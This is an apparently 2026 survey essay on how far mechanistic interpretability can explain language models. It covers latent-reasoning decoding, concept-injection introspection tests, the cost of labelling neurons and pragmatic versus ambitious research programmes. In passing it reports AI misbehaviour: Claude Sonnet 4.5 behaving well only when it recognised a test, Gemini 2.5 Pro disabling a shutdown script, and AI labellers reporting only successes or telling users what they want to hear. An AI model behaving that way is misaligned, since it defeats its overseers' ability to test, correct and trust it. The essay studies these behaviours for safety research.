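Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark and an important step for interpretability, but list several differences from brains. The J-space holds about 25 active words, though many describe the same idea, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. It also lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in a brain. In the same collection, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

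The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective), he objects that the lens selects representations by their effect on the output, so it is no surprise that the model can report them. He notes that even the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. He also cites an early outside analysis of open models that didn't find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers that the original paper shows for Sonnet 4.5.

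These objections are strong against the comparison with consciousness but weaker against using the lens as a detector. The definition of the lens guarantees some effect on words, but not that replacing "spider" with "ant" will make later layers look up the number of legs on an ant. The missing layer structure matters more in practice, because people using the lens on another model can't assume that the same layers will be informative.

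Hugging Face's *J-Space* proposes three requirements for a claimed representation: a way to identify it, evidence that it affects the result, and evidence that different computations use it. The last requirement has the weakest support. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, and got the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

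### Models that reason in vectors

Most reasoning models write their intermediate steps as text. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its final vector back in as the next input, without choosing a word, and repeats this several times before it answers. Its reasoning therefore affects the output but never appears as text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to read these vectors in two kinds of model, Coconut and CODI. Both were built on GPT-2 small and given six vectors per problem. They first checked whether the models needed the vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer without any of them, so even a detailed interpretation of the vectors could have described something irrelevant to the answer. On school arithmetic, the models needed about half to two-thirds of the vectors.

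For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They then worked backwards from the correct answer. In one problem, someone spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus. The total is 70 minutes, so 30 and 40 should appear at earlier positions, and the numbers that produce them should appear earlier still or be in the question. The search succeeded only if it found every step of a known solution.

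| Problems searched | Solution found in Coconut | Solution found in CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, numbers from the question allowed | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers, every number must appear in the vectors | 65% | 8% |
| Wrong answers, numbers from the question allowed | 36% | 24% |
| Control: best of five unrelated solutions, correct answers | 7% | 2% |

Decoding therefore failed for 7% and 29% of correct answers even under the easier rule, and longer problems were harder to decode. For Coconut, success fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, though there were only 13 five-step problems. Some failures came from the search rather than the model. In one case, the known solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46, but the model seems to have added all three numbers at once. The low scores for wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because a model that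 made a mistake may never have computed the correct steps.

Finding 30 and 40 in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used them. Other researchers tested this in a CODI model with a billion weights, on problems with two intermediate results. They found one result in the third vector and the other in the fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate result didn't hurt accuracy, but using an average from problems with different results did. This is good evidence that the vectors carry those results. However, CODI learns from written reasoning, so its vectors may be unusually easy to translate into words. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can use such vectors weakly or unevenly and rely on shortcuts instead.

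### Asking the model

Researchers could also ask a model what it is computing. But a language model was trained on many descriptions of thinking and can produce a plausible one without examining its own computation. Dehaene and Naccache mention evidence that when a language model explains how it added two numbers, the explanation has little to do with the method it used.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put known content into a model's internal states. To make a vector for text in capitals, for example, he recorded the model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

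Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In successful trials, the model mentioned the injection immediately, before it could have inferred it from its own output. This is evidence that some reports depend on internal state, but self-report is a poor way to search for subtle signals if it misses four out of five strong, artificial ones.

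Even when a model detects an injection, it may be guessing what was injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and named the concept in 13.9%, while Llama reported an injection in 31.7% and named the concept in 12.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses.

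The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, those guesses should have resembled it. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. With the injection at layer 35, Qwen produced wrong guesses after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual, and that the continuing injection then makes them more likely to name the right concept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the models mentioned the concept much less often.

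The evidence for detection is open to some doubt. Under one of the stronger injections, Qwen also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, so part of the effect is a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. But Qwen reported injections more often than that at the same setting, and neither model reported one in the trials without an injection.

Gurnee and colleagues got a different result for identification. They injected a concept only while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the user's message, then began its reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model named the right concept in most trials, although the injection had ended before the reply began. This suggests that some models can retrieve the content of an earlier state. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment doesn't show that the model would have noticed the injection by itself.

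Lederman and Mahowald also found a signal that never reached the output. They applied the logit lens to a model's middle layers in injection trials where it denied noticing anything. The odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell again in the late layers. The odds did not rise this way for ordinary control questions whose answer was "no".

### Memory without sustained firing

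Neuroscientists face a similar problem with working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. The traditional explanation is that neurons keep firing to represent the remembered item. Another possibility is that brief changes in synapses store the item while the neurons are mostly quiet, in which case a recording of their activity would not reveal it.

*Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (Wolff et al., 2017) looked for memories that don't show in ongoing brain activity by disturbing the network. Volunteers remembered the angle of a striped pattern while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. During the wait, the researchers flashed an image that contained no information about the angle. If the memory had altered the network, the response to the flash should depend on what the person was remembering. The researchers could decode the angle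 from this response, even for an item that the person was not attending to and whose angle they could not decode before the flash. They could not decode the angle of an item they had told the person to forget.

Barbosa and colleagues (2021) reanalysed these recordings and found that the unattended memories had not been silent. They could decode the memories before the flash by using more statistical power, or by measuring the strength of a brain rhythm instead of the raw voltage. The original analysis had therefore missed a signal that was present. Synaptic storage is still possible, but this experiment now gives much less support for it.

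Asking a language model about the length of a line resembles the flash, because it brings out a count that the lens had not shown. Both may change what they are meant to measure. A question can make a model compute a value for the first time, while the flash is less likely to prompt a new computation because it contains no request. Researchers can check whether a language model had already computed the value by running it on only the text before the question and looking for the value with another method.

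### When a search finds nothing

A negative result is stronger evidence of absence when the method more often finds similar computations that researchers know are present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and that a method detects such goals in 70% of models deliberately trained to have them, with no false alarms. If the same detection rate applies to this model, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3%. If the goal has an unfamiliar format that the method detects only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. Nobody knows which detection rate applies to a goal that arose without deliberate training, because deliberately trained examples may be easier to find.

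A search can also fail because the researcher's list of possibilities is wrong. A probe for deception tests only for what its training examples have in common, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search could recognise only solutions that someone had already written down. The Jacobian lens doesn't need such a list, but it is limited to single words and to effects that remain after averaging.

If removing a component (ablation) never changes the output over a wide range of inputs, researchers can conclude that the tested behaviour doesn't depend on it, whatever it computes. That may be enough for someone who cares only about behaviour, as long as no other component compensated for the removal and the tests included any inputs that would have activated the component. A full interpretation would still have to include what the component computes.

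## How much work would a complete account take, and is a partial one enough?

An account of what every component computes would be long even for an old model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. If a person needed ten minutes to describe each, the job would take 51,200 hours, or about 26 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Describing how the neurons work together would take far longer, because they form about 47 billion pairs. In 98% of these pairs, the neurons are in different layers, so the later one can read what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. At ten minutes a pair, the work would take 3.9 million years.

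The neurons in most pairs probably have little effect on each other, so researchers could skip those pairs. If only each neuron's 20 strongest outgoing connections matter, about 6 million connections remain. Suppose also that 99% of these repeat a known pattern and that a person can confirm each repeat in ten seconds. Such repetition might occur if, for example, the neurons for the twelve months all shared one arrangement.

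| What people examine in GPT-2 XL | Working years |
|---|---|
| Every neuron | 26 |
| Every pair of neurons | 3.9 million |
| The 20 strongest connections of each neuron | 512 |
| The same connections, if 99% repeat a known pattern | 14 |

The last two rows use invented numbers, but they show that the total work depends almost entirely on how orderly the network is. The total would fall further if each explained neuron helped explain its neighbours, as Cammarata believes. It would rise if the weak connections mattered, which they could if many of them pushed in the same direction.

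Larger models need much more work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Studying a billion concepts for ten minutes each would take about 83,000 working years. He also expects there to be millions of circuits. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) notes that DeepMind researchers needed months to study how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the parts they had identified worked less well.

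### Letting AI write the labels

Automated interpretability replaces most of this labour with AI. One language model writes a label, another uses the label to predict activations, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to dictionary entries.

For example, suppose a neuron responds to dates, and the test text is "on 3 May they march".

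| | on | 3 | May | they | march | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 | |
| Predicted from "dates and names of months" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Predicted from "dates, but not the verb 'march'" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The first label is wrong about "march" but would still pass OpenAI's threshold of 0.7, which only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons reached in 2023.

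Barez and colleagues describe newer systems that do more than write labels. These agents are language models that choose their own experiments and tools. To look for hidden gender bias, an agent could train a probe to read gender from a model's activations, then change the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's answers shift. An agent can also write prompts and compare the replies, without looking inside the model. Results so far are mixed, and the survey by Barez and colleagues cites a finding that current tools for reading activations, including models trained to answer questions about them, don't clearly help agents.

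AI agents have done better on the related problem of finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they outperformed human researchers at this. Researchers can judge those methods by how well the trained model performs, but nobody has a set of correct explanations of a large model's neurons to check proposed ones against.

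Writing the labels needn't be expensive. If labelling and testing one neuron took 10,000 tokens at a dollar per million, it would cost about $3,000 to cover every neuron in GPT-2 XL and $10 million to cover a billion features. Preparing the features can cost more. Making the feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 took Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 interview with Nanda.

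People would still have to check some of the labels. Barez and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of, for instance, 5%. Checking 5% would take one person about 15 months for GPT-2 XL's neurons and more than 4,000 years for a billion features.

### Plausible but wrong labels

In a 2021 study that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, researchers collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a Google language model, and found a compelling pattern. When they used a different set of texts, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. An AI that labels neurons can be misled in the same way, and if one model writes all the labels, it can repeat the mistake across the whole network. Barez and colleagues also warn that language models may report only their successes, or tailor explanations to what the user seems to want to hear.

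The survey proposes several checks on the labels. The human reviewers shouldn't know which labels have already passed automatic tests. A second labeller can label the same features, and any disagreement prompts a review. Researchers can also measure the labeller's error rate on features they already understand, and build decoy features to fool it. For some labels, they should change the activations to see whether the feature has the effect its label implies.

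A random sample gives a good estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it is a poor way to find a few errors that matter. If ten labels in the whole network are dangerously misleading, a 5% sample has a 60% chance of including none of them.

Careful people also produce plausible explanations that turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda published an account of how small networks combine reorderings. In 2024, another team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and published a broader account that covers them. Nanda told Wiblin that he thinks he believes the third paper, but isn't entirely sure. If experts needed three attempts to explain a tiny network that does one task, one automatic pass over a large model will probably leave many errors.

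### Explanations that only an AI can follow

Suppose an AI system produced a billion-line account of a model, used it to predict the model's behaviour correctly, and could not make it any simpler. People could rely on its predictions, but the account would be closer to an emulation than a full interpretation, because the definition used here requires that people be able to check the account and use it themselves.

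But people don't have to follow every line of an account to check it. Mathematicians accept some computer-generated proofs that nobody has read in full, because a short program that people understand has verified each step. An account of a neural network could earn similar trust if a person could pick any line, read it and test it. However, most claims about what a neuron means can't be checked mechanically. If one language model writes the claims and another is the only judge, the second may make the same mistakes as the first.

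People can also learn some knowledge that originated in an AI. Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted strategic ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that people had never discovered, and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. This is encouraging for single concepts, but the study taught only a handful of ideas, and the pupils were experts.

### The case for aiming at everything

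Leo Gao still wants researchers to pursue complete understanding. He compares existing methods to debugging a program by having it print a few values, which gives a few clues at a time and can mislead. A proper debugger lets the programmer look at everything, and often reveals assumptions they hadn't noticed. Gao expects complete understanding to help in a similar way when two explanations of a model predict the same outward behaviour, for example when the model might either share its developers' aims or be pretending to.

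Gao also argues that understanding remains useful as AI systems change. Future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. He is therefore willing to start with small models, as in his work on sparse transformers. He also wants stricter tests, but thinks researchers have little incentive to adopt them because better work judged by a stricter test can look no more impressive than older work.

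The main objection to studying small models is that the findings may mislead researchers about large ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) warns that toy models and GPT-2 small are so unlike frontier models that researchers may end up studying quirks of the small models. It also sees no sign that training models to be interpretable will become cheap enough for the largest ones. Large models now also reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, with random choices along the way, so an explanation of how a model picks its next word would cover only one step of the process.

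A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone before they had them. This is a fair defence of basic research in general, but it doesn't help us judge whether this programme resembles Newton's or one of the many that failed.

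### The pragmatic programme

Nanda led the work on clock addition, one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but he no longer expects anything similar for large models. He told Wiblin that he used to see a low chance of the field being an "incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance of it being a "medium big deal". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he presented his team's new approach of working on safety problems that researchers can test on existing models.

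Google DeepMind calls these test problems proxy tasks because they stand in for problems with future AI that nobody can study yet. In one, some researchers train a model to have a secret goal, and others try to discover it. The team recommends trying the simplest method first and giving up on an open-ended idea if it shows no promise within a set time, ideally about two weeks.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a direction for this awareness by comparing the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted that direction while the tests ran. The measured rate rose to about 8%. The researchers did not know how the model recognised a test, and the dictionaries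 that the field had spent years developing did no better than this one direction.

This is a strong example of useful partial understanding, but the 8% is hard to interpret. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, which might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind accepts that ruling this out is a core difficulty. Anthropic's team also found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so a model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test. Knowing how the model recognises tests would help, which is the kind of understanding Gao wants.

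Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its activations. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and traced the behaviour to confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This worked because the reasoning was readable and seemed to reflect the real cause of the behaviour, and neither is guaranteed in future models.

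Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss real deception. The team considers the attempt at complete understanding one bet among several and does not claim that it is impossible, but argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more elsewhere.

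### Would 90% be enough?

An earlier public debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, contains the best argument that a mostly complete explanation could miss what matters. One participant estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word statistics would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. A 90% explanation might therefore cover only abilities that weaker and safer models already had.

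The other side replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better on every word, so researchers could study those cases directly. They also doubted that anyone could reach 99%, because a model may be a large collection of ordinary rules of thumb that interfere with one another. But they agreed that a safety case that lists all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive would probably need about 99.9%.

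Whether a partial account is enough depends on its use. Finding one dangerous mechanism is useful even if the rest of the model is not understood, but showing that no such mechanism exists requires some guarantee about the rest, since hidden structure could overturn the conclusion. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to say, for instance, that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores, rather than that none exists.

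Nanda thinks no method will provide the stronger guarantee, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of those models will get past all three. But if 10% of dangerous models are of a kind that every safeguard misses, at least 10% will get through. Interpretability is therefore valuable if it fails in different cases from the other methods. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, reading its activations may reveal a problem that behavioural tests would miss.

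### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei announced in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is much less than a full interpretation, and he compared it to a medical scan that finds disease without explaining the whole body. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He wanted faster progress because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

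Amodei's optimism rested partly on an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and several others had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, the flaw was deliberate, and the teams knew there was one to find. Amodei also cited the more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them were ever active in testing. If the model has a billion concepts, 12 million is about 1% of them.

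The 2027 target now looks unlikely to be met. Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour and can fail without warning in use. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as revised in May 2026, doesn't repeat the target. Anthropic set a more modest goal of including interpretability findings in systematic assessments of its models by 1 October 2026, and of testing the assessment methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

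### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers study models at too detailed a level. Meteorologists don't track individual air molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

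Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and judge the returns on more than a decade of work to be "roughly nonexistent". For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision, looked convincing for years, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead. This method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

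Their argument about length is weaker than it looks, because a long account can still be usable. Their better argument is that a short explanation leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But representation engineering has the same problem. A direction for honesty is an average over many examples, and it may not work in an unusual situation that none of them covered. Barez and colleagues report that directions found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

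Later events have partly supported Hendrycks and Hiscott. When they wrote in May 2025, Google DeepMind had only reduced its work on SAEs, and it changed its approach more widely later that year. The direction that revealed Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour was also the kind of tool Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. But the later evidence that many single neurons are readable counts against their suspicion that models may not work with human-understandable concepts at all.

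### The range of positions in 2026

Few researchers now have to choose between explaining everything and explaining nothing. Barez and colleagues compare six approaches, which many people combine.

| Approach | Aim | Expected time to impact | Ability to scale | Robustness to a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with specific safety tasks | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand the whole mechanism | Long | Low | High |
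| Developmental | Explain how abilities form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and change what training produces | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Find and explain parts with AI | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the survey's judgements, not measurements. The "high" rating for the ambitious approach describes what a finished account would offer, since nobody has one for a large model. The approaches also depend on each other. People can't label a billion features by hand, so a complete account of a frontier model would have to be largely automated. It would then be only as robust to deception as the AI that wrote it and the checks people were able to make.
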